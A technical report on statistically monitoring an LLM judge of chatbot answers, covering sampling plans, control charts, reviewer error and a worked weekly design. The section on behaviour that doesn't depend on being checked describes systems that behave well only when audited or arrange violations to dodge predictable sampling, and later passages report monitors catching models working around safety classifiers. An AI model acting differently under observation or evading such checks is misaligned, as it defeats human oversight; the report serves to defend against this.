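A judge with a 1% false-pass rate should pass 299 independent reviews with no errors found only 5% of the time. If the reviews come from 30 whole conversations instead, that chance rises to about 20%, assuming the rates of individual conversations follow a beta distribution. The plan's formula gives 34% for an effective sample size of 107, which is too pessimistic here because the design effect describes the variance of a count, not the chance that the count is zero. Under the same beta model, the p-chart's average time between false alarms drops from 231 weeks to about 18.

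The simplest fix is to sample individual answers instead of whole conversations. Even if every conversation has ten answers, a random sample of 300 answers would include only eight or nine pairs from the same conversation, and the design effect would be about 1.01. Reviewers can still read the rest of the conversation for context, as long as they score only the sampled answer. An operator that scores whole conversations needs 56 of them, or 560 answers, to bring the 20% back to 5%.

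Clustering greatly increases the standard error on some real tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates *clustered standard errors*, which add a term to the usual variance for every pair of questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

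Clustered standard errors need many groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50, below which the estimate tends to be too small, so 30 conversations aren't enough. Clustering also can't help when the sample contains no errors, because the estimated standard error is then zero. For small clustered samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

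Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't produce independent evidence. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge 250 answers ten times each, under three prompts. On the easier set of answers, ten verdicts gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a judge that misreads an answer tends to misread it every time. A standard model that treats the ten verdicts as independent gave 95% intervals for the miss rate that did not contain the correct value in any of 42 settings.

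Adding a parameter for the correlation raised that coverage to about 90% on the easier set, where the intervals became twelve times as wide, but to only 57% on the harder set. Most of the remaining failures came from settings in which the judge accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Detecting such a judge with this model requires human labels.

### A constant rate from week to week

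The p-chart's limits account only for random sampling variation. They assume that the underlying rate is the same every week, but holidays, product launches and changes of topic all move it a little. These shifts hardly matter with 300 reviews. If the false-pass rate varied between weeks with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the standard deviation of the weekly results would rise only from 0.41 to 0.42 percentage points.

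Variation in the true share of flagged answers between weeks matters much more on a chart of the judge's 50,000 verdicts. The limits around a 5% share are only 0.29 percentage points on either side. If the true share varies between weeks with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the chart signals in 35% of weeks.

Statisticians call such extra variation *overdispersion*. David Laney's *p′-chart* adjusts the limits for it, and *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* sets out the steps:

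1. For each week, divide the distance between the share and the overall average by the standard deviation that the binomial formula predicts. The result is *z*.
2. Average the absolute differences between successive values of *z*, and divide by 1.128. The result is σ_z, which is about 1 if sampling luck explains all the variation.
3. Multiply the width of the usual limits by σ_z.

In the example σ_z is about 3.2, and the limits widen to 0.95 points on either side.

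Ignoring overdispersion can make ordinary performance look exceptional. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared results from 41 hospitals and estimated the overdispersion at 4.39, where 1 would mean none. Several hospitals looked like outliers before correction for overdispersion, but only two did afterwards, one worse than expected and one better.

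An operator can test for overdispersion by calculating the ratio of the observed variation to the variation the binomial model predicts. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a hospital improvement project, switched to a p′-chart because this ratio exceeded its 95% upper limit.

*The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) describes a chart that estimates the spread entirely from differences between successive points and widens the limits for points based on less data. In the paper's example, average blood-sugar results at a Danish children's clinic seemed to signal a change in April 2020. The signal disappeared once the limits reflected how few patients the clinic had seen during the first month of lockdown. An operator whose reviewers complete only 150 reviews in a holiday week needs the same adjustment. Limits calculated from fewer than about 20 to 25 points are less reliable.

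Widening the limits treats the extra variation as normal, so the operator should look for its cause first. If most of it comes from medication questions, a separate chart for those questions will be more useful than wide limits for everything.

Neither chart works well with strong *autocorrelation*, in which neighbouring weeks resemble each other. Differences between successive weeks are then small, so they understate the spread. In the simplest model, each week's deviation from the average is φ times the previous week's deviation, plus new noise. *Mathematical and Algorithmic Advances in Machine Learning for Statistical Process Control* gives a formula for how much autocorrelation inflates the variance of an average. For an average over many weeks, the factor is (1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ), so a φ of 0.5 triples the variance.

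*The CHEWMA Chart* reports that autocorrelation most affects charts that accumulate past results. When φ is 0.5, an EWMA with λ at 0.2 has a standard deviation about 1.5 times what its formula assumes, so limits meant to be 2.9 standard deviations from the centre are only 1.9 away. *Statistical process control of mortality series* reports that monthly deaths in Australian and New Zealand intensive care showed autocorrelation at gaps of up to 24 months.

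The usual fix for autocorrelation is to fit a time-series model and chart its residuals instead of the results. The Ljung–Box test checks whether any autocorrelation remains in the residuals. Charting residuals detects lasting changes more slowly, because the model soon starts to predict the new level. When φ is 0.5, a lasting rise appears at full size in one residual and at half size in all later ones. This method suits the share of flagged answers better than the false passes, because 1.5 false passes a week is very little data for fitting a time-series model.

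### A trustworthy reference check

If reviewers wrongly fail 1% of acceptable answers, they will report about three spurious failures in 300 passed answers, on top of an average of 1.5 real false passes. The judge's false-pass rate then appears to be 1.5% instead of 0.5%, which is above the tolerance, and the chance of finding no failures in 299 reviews falls from 22% to about 1%.

A control chart can include a constant reviewer error in its baseline, but the error makes the chart less sensitive. When the true rate triples, the apparent rate rises only from 1.5% to 2.5%. The p-chart then takes 7.6 weeks on average to detect the change, compared with 3.4 without the error, and gives slightly more false alarms.

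Missed violations are harder to notice than false alarms because they make the results look good. If reviewers recognise only 80% of violations, a judge with a 1% violation rate gets 299 clean reviews 9% of the time instead of 5%. The operator would need 373 clean reviews to bring that back to 5%.

*Adjudication* removes spurious failures with little extra work. A second reviewer checks every answer that the first one failed, four or five a week, and a third decides when they disagree. If each reviewer independently fails 1% of acceptable answers, spurious failures drop from three to about 0.06. If each catches 90% of violations, the procedure still catches 89%.

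The benefit of adding reviewers depends on their making different mistakes. If the correlation between their errors on acceptable answers is 0.5, a second reviewer repeats half of the first one's spurious failures. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes the same limit for factory gauges. Averaging *r* readings divides the variance of independent random error by *r*, but it doesn't reduce a bias or drift that all the readings share. When reviewers share a misreading of the policy, adding more of them will only repeat the mistake, so the operator has to clarify the policy.

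Adjudicating failures also never finds violations the first reviewer overlooked. To find those, a second reviewer has to read a random sample of the answers the first one accepted. The operator can also mix unmarked answers with known verdicts into the reviewer's queue to measure the rates of missed violations and false alarms, and to see whether they change over time.

### A known baseline

Acceptance plans need no baseline because they compare the judge with a fixed tolerance, but control charts compare it with its own past rate, which the operator has to estimate. The table shows what can happen when the operator calculates p-chart limits from only four weeks of data (1,200 reviews) and the true rate is 0.5%.

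| False passes found in four weeks | Probability | Chart signals at | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 28% | 4 or fewer | 15 or fewer | 1.5 or fewer |
| 5 | 16% | 5 | 55 | 2.1 |
| 6–7 | 30% | 6 | 231 | 3.4 |
| 8–9 | 17% | 7 | 1,100 | 6.0 |
| 10 or more | 8% | 8 or more | Over 6,000 | 12 or more |

The operator can't tell which row applies. Even 25 baseline weeks leave a 38% chance of a chart that signals at five or fewer.

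Averaging over possible baselines hides how often many charts give false alarms. The average time between false alarms across all the charts in the table is well above 231 weeks because a few charts almost never signal, but 44% of the charts give a false alarm at least once every 55 weeks. Jiang and Yang therefore distinguish the average over possible baselines from the performance of the chart the operator runs.

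*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) studies a CUSUM chart designed to average 100 observations between false alarms. When the baseline was estimated from past data, the actual average varied substantially from chart to chart, even with 1,000 past observations. The paper's correction simulates many new baselines from the estimated one and measures how far the threshold chosen from each would miss the right value. It then raises the real threshold enough to cover, for example, 90% of these misses. About nine in ten charts corrected this way average at least the intended time between false alarms.

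A simple version for the operator is to set the limit as if the stable rate were at its 95% upper confidence limit. After a baseline of six false passes in four weeks, the chart would signal at nine in a week and take about 26 weeks to detect a tripled rate. After a baseline of 38 in 25 weeks, it would signal at seven and take six weeks, so a longer baseline helps much more than a cautious limit based on a short one.

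The baseline length needed varies by chart. Jiang and Yang cite a recommendation of at least 300 observations for charts of single measurements, and a correction that reduces this to about 40 under particular assumptions. When failures are rare and most counts are zero, far more data is needed. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) recommends at least 1,000 observations for such counts and warns that a small baseline may contain only zeros. If the judge's false-pass rate were 0.05%, there would be a 55% chance that four weeks of reviews contained no false passes.

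### A single chart

A company that monitors 40 topics, languages or customers will see many more false alarms than one that monitors a single stream. If each chart has a 0.45% chance of a false alarm each week, the company should expect 0.18 false alarms a week, or one every five or six weeks. Staff who investigate nine or ten false alarms a year may start to ignore real alarms.

The simplest correction uses the *union bound*, which says that the chance of at least one false alarm is no more than the sum of the separate chances. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) applies it to successive points on one chart, but it also holds across charts, whether or not they are independent. To keep the 40 charts together to one false alarm every 231 weeks, each can have only about a 0.011% chance of a false alarm per week. Even with 300 reviews per chart, each chart would then have to signal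 at nine false passes instead of six, and would take about 26 weeks to detect a tripled false-pass rate.

A less strict aim is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. Dolin and colleagues recommend this for companies with many monitors, and one of the methods they name, e-BH, works with e-processes. To limit this rate to 10% across 40 charts, the operator ranks the charts by wealth, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th chart has a wealth of at least 40 ÷ (0.1 × *k*), and raises an alarm on the top *k*. A chart needs a wealth of 400 to raise an alarm alone, but only 100 if three other charts have also reached 100.

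Corrections for multiple comparisons have to cover every chart the operator looked at. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, adjusts for all comparisons between models, including those a user might prefer not to report.

A change in the judge often affects all 40 streams at once. The operator can detect it sooner by keeping one pooled chart with normal limits and using the strict limits only on the charts for individual topics.

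### Random selection

Every claim about unreviewed answers depends on how the operator chose the reviewed ones. Enlarging a convenience sample doesn't correct its selection bias, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

Reviewers with a backlog might skip long answers. If the judge's overall false-pass rate is 0.5%, and long answers make up 20% of those it passes and have a false-pass rate of 2%, the rate for the rest is 0.125%. Skipping the long answers then raises the chance of finding no false passes in 299 reviews from 22% to 69%. If the rate on long answers later jumped to 10%, the overall rate would exceed 2%, but the reviewers' results wouldn't change.

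User complaints have a different gap, since people report only what they notice. Suppose half of the week's 238 false passes are insults, of which users report 20%, and half are wrong medicine doses, of which they report 1%. The operator receives about 25 complaints, almost all about insults. If the wrong doses triple, false passes double to 476, but complaints rise only to about 27. Complaints are useful for finding individual failures and new kinds of failure, but a week with few complaints isn't evidence of a low rate of false passes.

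Software should draw the sample, and reviewers should record any selected answer they couldn't review instead of replacing it with an easier one. The operator can compare the reviewed answers with all passed answers on topic, length, time of day and judge score. A mismatch reveals a faulty selection, but the two groups can match on all of these and still differ in something nobody recorded.

### Failures spread evenly

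The average error rate can stay low despite a short, serious fault. If a faulty update produces 50 bad answers in one week, a random sample of 300 from the 47,500 passed answers has only about a 27% chance of including one or more of them. The plan is working as designed, because 50 bad answers are about 0.1% of the total, far below the 1% tolerance. But the tolerance applies to the average, and 50 wrong doses sent to patients of one clinic may do more harm than 50 scattered lapses in tone.

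A fault that produces 50 bad answers every week has a 96% chance of appearing in the sample within ten weeks. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that lasts only one week, reviewers would have to read about 2,760 answers.

Dividing the reviews evenly among groups doesn't solve this. Suppose the passed answers come from 95 customers with 500 answers each, and all 50 bad answers went to one customer. Three reviews per customer give the same 27% chance of finding a bad answer. Thirty per customer raise the chance to 96% but require 2,850 reviews in total. Stratified sampling saves effort only if the operator has some idea where to look, for instance because one customer has just received a new feature.

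Checks that cover every answer are better suited to such bursts. Software can group nearly identical answers, so that reviewing one answer reveals a whole cluster. A strong model can read all 47,500 answers, and if it recognises 80% of the violations, it will find about 40 of the 50. Reviewers will still have to separate these from its false flags. Dolin and colleagues propose a separate test of whether errors have become concentrated in particular subgroups.

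### Behaviour that doesn't depend on being checked

A clean sample supports a claim about the unreviewed answers only if the system behaves the same whether or not an answer is selected for audit. Its behavior can differ unintentionally, for example if the operator sends audited traffic through a test server that runs a different version of the judge. If none of the 300 audited answers are false passes but 5% of the other 47,200 are, every weekly sample is clean while 2,360 violations reach users.

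Drawing the sample after the answers are logged keeps the bound on false passes valid even if someone knows the sampling rate and has arranged the violations to avoid notice. The week's 47,500 passed answers then contain a fixed number of false passes, so the number in a random draw of 300 follows the hypergeometric distribution, however those false passes arose.

This protection requires a complete log that nobody can change before the draw, and a selection that nobody can predict. A rule that takes every 158th answer is predictable, and so is a random-number generator with a known starting value. The operator should also keep the selection secret until reviewers have finished, so that nobody can correct the chosen answers first.

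The bound covers only the period the sample came from. A system whose behaviour depends on the overall level of checking could perform well during a closely watched trial and worse afterwards. In the extreme case for Dodge's plan, a judge makes mistakes only after full checking ends. Random sampling therefore has to continue at some rate after the trial. An operator that relies on announced audits can test for a difference by secretly drawing a second sample from the ordinary log and comparing the two failure rates.

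### Tests and repairs

| Assumption | Methods affected | How to test it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are independent | Binomial plans, p-charts, CUSUM and ordinary standard errors, when whole conversations enter the sample | Estimate the correlation within conversations | Draw single answers, or use methods for clustered data |
| The stable rate is constant | p-charts, especially with large samples | Compare observed with binomial variation | Separate the causes, or use a p′- or I′-chart |
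| Weeks have no memory | All control charts, especially EWMA and CUSUM | Ljung–Box test | Chart the residuals of a time-series model |
| The reference check is correct | Every method that uses human labels | Second reviews and hidden items with known verdicts | Adjudicate failures and reread some accepted answers |
| The baseline is known | Control charts, and e-processes that test for a rise above it | Confidence interval for the baseline rate | A longer baseline, or limits that allow for the uncertainty |
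| There is only one chart | Any set of charts or tests | Add up the expected false alarms | A pooled chart, stricter limits or false-discovery control |
| Selection is random | Every estimate, plan or chart based on a sample | Compare reviewed answers with all answers | Let software draw the sample, and record missing reviews |
| Failures are spread evenly | Plans and charts for the overall rate | Look for clusters by topic, customer and time | Sample suspect groups separately, or run a stronger check on everything |
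| Behaviour doesn't depend on being checked | Every method based on a sample | Compare announced audits with a secret sample | Select secretly, after the event, from a complete log |

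## Monitoring schemes in use and a complete worked design

Netflix has published one of the few schemes for monitoring a judge that is described in enough detail to examine. Each week of a five-week test, Kong and colleagues drew about 300 recommendation explanations for human rating. They divided the sample by the judge's decision: served without revision, served after revision, or dropped. They also favoured newer titles, where they expected drift to appear first. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict became the reference.

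Kong and colleagues scored the judge and each rater against that majority on three measures: the share of bad explanations caught, the share of good ones passed, and the share of bad ones rejected for the right reason. They planned to raise an alert if, on any measure,

judge's score < raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

An alert would start a revision of the judge's instructions, which a person would have to approve before deployment. No alert occurred, so the team has tested this procedure only offline.

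### What five weeks without an alert can show

A standard deviation calculated from three raters is very unstable. If scores are normally distributed, it falls between 0.23 and 1.73 times its true value in 90% of weeks. The table shows the effect on one measure, assuming that there are exactly three raters and that the judge's and raters' scores are independent and have the same spread.

| Judge's true score | Chance of an alert each week | Chance of no alert in five weeks |
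|---|---|---|
| Equal to a typical rater's | 11% | 55% |
| One standard deviation lower | 31% | 16% |
| Two standard deviations lower | 57% | 1.5% |

The five weeks without an alert are therefore good evidence against a large gap between the judge and the raters, but weak evidence against a small one. Netflix ran the test on three measures, for the full sample and for new titles. If the judge had only matched the raters, it should have caused about three alerts by chance in that time. It caused none, which suggests that it agreed with the majority better than a typical rater did, or that the panels had more than three raters.

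The test is harder for the judge than for the raters, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. If three raters and a judge each make independent mistakes on 10% of items, each rater agrees with the raters' majority 91% of the time, and the judge agrees with it only 88% of the time.

Kong and colleagues expect the band to widen when explanations are harder to rate, because raters then disagree more. But the standard deviation measures only how much the raters' overall scores differ, so it can miss disagreement about individual explanations. If each of three raters dissents on a different ten explanations out of 100, all three score 90% and the band has no width, although they disagreed on 30 explanations.

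Kong and colleagues don't report how large a decline the scheme could detect. The scheme also checks each week separately, so a judge that stays just inside the band never triggers an alert, however long the decline lasts. They suggest that a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass points to a change in the model writing the explanations, not in the judge. But a stricter judge would also lower that share, so the team would need an anchor set to tell the two apart.

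In the weekly reading, raters found problems that the scores didn't reveal. Some explanations were borderline, and their acceptability depended on how confidently the model had phrased them. Some compared stand-up specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing. These problems may not affect the judge's agreement with the raters, because both follow the same guidelines. When such a pattern recurs, the writing experts revise the guidelines and the team retunes the judge.

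### Other published practice

Meta's experience shows how long a bad judge can go unnoticed. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe a panel of judges that evaluates conversations between customers and business chatbots. They measure it by its *net detection rate*, the share of bad items it flags minus the share of good items it flags. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one 0. (The judge in the running example scores 0.84.)

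The panel had been in production for over a year when Luo and Gao first measured it against audited human labels. It scored −0.022 at detecting failures of the chatbot's own abilities, no better than chance. The metrics for its individual parts had all looked acceptable, and the people working alongside it had compensated for its mistakes. The score rose to 0.55 over later audits, but the judges, guidelines, reviewers and samples all changed too, so the figures don't show which change helped.

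In Meta's process, the judge and a first reviewer label each sampled conversation separately. A more experienced reviewer settles disagreements after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. This directs skilled labour to the cases that most obviously need it, but a failure that both the judge and the first reviewer miss counts as agreement. Meta also hides items with known answers in the reviewers' queue. Late in the study, the reviewers' labels agreed completely with the audit labels. Luo and Gao treat this as a loss of measurement rather than evidence of perfect reviewing.

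In medicine, Dolin and colleagues describe monitoring after deployment as manual, sporadic and reactive. Clinicians typically check average performance, so patients may already have been harmed by the time somebody notices a decline. Dolin and colleagues propose one test for a fall in performance since deployment and another for performance below a fixed minimum. Both tests assume that the model is acceptable until the data show otherwise. That suits an alarm, but in a hospital with very few labels a model would nearly always pass, so neither test can justify checking less. Their proposal covers predictive models but not language models.

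*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers language-model judges. Among 36 studies that involved people, the median number of human validators was three. The review recommends an alert when performance on fixed cases moves more than 5% from its baseline, and a formal review when people override more than 15% of verdicts. Fixed percentages like these don't transfer well. In the running example, people would override about 2.5% of verdicts in a normal week and 3.4% after the false-pass rate had tripled, so the 15% limit would not trigger a review.

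Some organisations validate a judge and then use it without regular rechecks. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, tested judges of AI-written news answers on held-out sets of roughly 100 to 160 expert-labelled items. They keep about 65% of their test prompts fixed to compare models over time, but describe no recurring human check of the judges. News changes quickly, so these judges are at particular risk of drifting from expert judgement. The low cost of automated grading makes this approach tempting. RAND, a US research organisation, reports that its best automated grader cost several orders of magnitude less than human graders, although the average errors of its automated graders ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points.

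AI laboratories' public documents tend to describe what automated monitors catch in more detail than how people check the monitors. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a model reviews the agents' sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. By reading those sessions, people can find false alarms but not the risky sessions that the model failed to flag.

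Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring caught certain problems, such as working around safety classifiers, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A reader would need the monitor's miss rate to turn that figure into a rate of misbehaviour. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, compared monitors against severity labels that several models produced together, and warns against treating those labels as absolute truth.

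A monitor can also fail by not running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use switched off a classifier's blocking and logging for about 50,000 contractors. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so no sampling plan based on the logs could have found those exchanges.

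### Tolerance and baseline for the running example

The operator first sets the tolerated rate, here violations in at most 1% of passed answers. The operator then needs a baseline study before relying on the judge. The acceptance plan with 3,140 reviews and 22 allowed false passes suits such a study.

The study can also supply the anchors. At a 0.5% rate, 3,140 reviews should find about 16 false passes, and reviewing about 150 flagged answers should find about 90 violations that the judge caught. The operator can combine 14 of the false passes with 86 of the caught violations, to match the judge's 14% miss rate, and add 100 acceptable answers.

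Including a second reading of every reported false pass, the study takes about 3,340 reviews and costs about $6,700 at the earlier price of $2 each. The regular reviewers would need eleven weeks, so the operator should hire temporary help to finish in four. In the meantime, a strong model could screen all the passed answers for about $74 a week.

### Dividing the 300 weekly reviews

| Reviews | Material | Purpose |
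|---|---|---|
| 240 | Passed answers, drawn at random | Detect a rise in the false-pass rate |
| 30 | Flagged answers, drawn at random | Track how many flags are wrong |
| 30 | About 26 old anchors, plus second readings of reported false passes | Check the reviewers and keep the anchor labels current |

Most reviews go to passed answers because only these reviews measure the false-pass rate directly. Thirty flagged answers a week are enough to estimate the share of wrong flags over four weeks with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The judge can rescore all 200 anchors every week for about four cents, so reviewers only need to relabel them. At 26 a week, this takes about eight weeks.

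Reviewers should see everything in one unmarked queue. About one in nine first readings will then be of a violation, compared with one in 200 if they read only passed answers, and the higher rate should help keep them alert.

### Charts and thresholds

| Signal | Alarm | Expected false alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli CUSUM of false passes, tuned to a rise from 0.5% to 1% | Total reaches 2.9 | 1.0 |
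| Share of all answers flagged | More than 0.95 percentage points from 5% | 0.14 |
| Judge's verdicts on the 200 anchors | At least 11 differ from the stored verdicts | 0.15 |
| Reviewers' labels on old anchors | At least 13 disagreements in four weeks | 0.08 |

The operator should expect about four false alarms every three years. The limits on the flagged share allow for ordinary variation between weeks. The anchor figure assumes that 2% of an unchanged judge's verdicts differ between runs, and the reviewer figure assumes 5.5% disagreement with the stored labels. The operator should measure both rates before setting the limits.

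On the CUSUM, each false pass adds 0.693 and each acceptable answer subtracts about 0.005. Starting from zero, the chart signals after five false passes within about 115 reviews, or seven within about 390. This threshold is much lower than the earlier 4.53 because investigating a false alarm might take only 300 extra reviews, or $600, whereas a doubled false-pass rate costs about $47,000 a week at $200 per violation. The lower threshold cuts the average time to detect a doubling from about eight weeks to 4.8.

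The baseline remains a weak point because 16 false passes in 3,140 reviews are consistent with any rate from about 0.3% to 0.8%. If the true stable rate is 0.6%, the CUSUM gives a false alarm every 23 weeks instead of every 52. The operator should recalculate the baseline after a year without a confirmed change, when there will be about 12,500 more reviews to use.

How quickly the scheme detects a change depends on the source.

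| Change | Share flagged | Anchors | CUSUM, average weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot produces twice as many violations of the same kinds | Rises to 8%, alarm that week | No alarm | 4.6 |
| The judge misses 27% of violations instead of 14% | Falls to 4.5%, no alarm | 96% chance of an alarm that week | 4.8 |
| A new dose limit turns 1% of passed answers into violations | No change | No change | 2.1 |

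The first two changes both raise the false-pass rate to about 1%, and a signal that takes little effort to collect catches each within a week. The human reviews matter most for the third kind of change, loss of fit, but they catch it only if somebody tells the reviewers about the new dose limit.

If only the reviews can detect a change, the violation rate must rise from 0.5% to about 1.3% for the scheme to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the rise within four weeks. The chance is 91% for a rise to 1.5%, but only about 50% for a rise to 1%. A rate of 1.3% adds 380 violations a week compared with 0.5%, so as many as 1,500 extra violations could reach users in those four weeks.

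### Whether to reduce the checks

The 300 reviews cost $600 a week. The operator could permit reduced checking when three conditions hold:

- Reviewers have found at most six false passes in the latest 1,200 passed answers, which takes five weeks to establish.
- No alarm is open.
- The judge, the chatbot, the policy and the incoming questions haven't materially changed during those weeks.

It could then review 120 passed answers a week instead of 240 and keep the other 60 reviews unchanged. This would save $240 a week, or about $12,500 a year. But the CUSUM would take 9.5 weeks to detect a doubling instead of 4.8, which would let through about 1,100 more violations at a cost of about $225,000. The saving is worthwhile only if a doubling that the cheap signals miss happens less than once every 18 years.

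At these prices, the operator should keep all 300 reviews even when the judge qualifies for fewer. Reviewing the additional 240 passed answers a week would cost about $25,000 a year and pay for itself if it caught one such doubling every four or five years. If a violation cost $10 instead of $200, reduced checking would be reasonable unless such changes happened more than about once a year.

### Returning to full checking

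Reduced checking should end when any of the four alarms goes off or a known change breaks the third condition. Luo and Gao also require a new measurement when the process that produces the human labels changes.

The operator should also compare the number of verdicts in the judge's log with the delivery system's count of answers sent. Sending a few known violations through a test account each day would show whether blocking and logging still work. If either check fails, the operator should end reduced checking at once.

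### Responding to an alarm

| Alarm | First check | Response if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor verdicts change | Rescore the anchors to rule out a bad run | Restore the old judge, or have a strong model screen passed answers while a new one qualifies |
| Flagged share changes, anchors steady | Compare the date with chatbot releases and read flagged answers by topic | Repair the chatbot, or study the new questions separately |
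| CUSUM signals, anchors steady | Confirm the false passes and look for a shared topic or cause | Repair the chatbot or revise the judge's instructions |
| Reviewers disagree with old labels | Have experienced reviewers settle the disputed cases | Clarify the policy, relabel the anchors and correct recent results |
| Verdicts are missing | Find which answers skipped the judge | Treat them as unchecked and screen them all |

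The CUSUM alarm is the hardest to interpret, because either a worse chatbot or a loss of fit can trigger it while the anchors stay steady. The operator will have only a handful of false passes to read. If they are familiar violations that have become more common, the chatbot is the more likely cause. If they concern a new subject or rule, the judge's instructions probably no longer fit. Using the next week's 30 flagged reviews and some extra ones on the suspected topic should help identify the cause, while the 240 random reviews continue.

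A revised judge must qualify again before the operator relies on it. The weekly reviews find only one or two false passes, too few to use for both revising the instructions and testing the revised judge. After the repair, the operator should restart the CUSUM with a head start.

The operator also needs a routine for weeks with no alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Netflix's raters found gaps in the guidelines during weeks when every score was inside its band. Reviewers should therefore be able to report an answer that follows the policy but still seems wrong, and someone with authority over the policy should read those reports every week.
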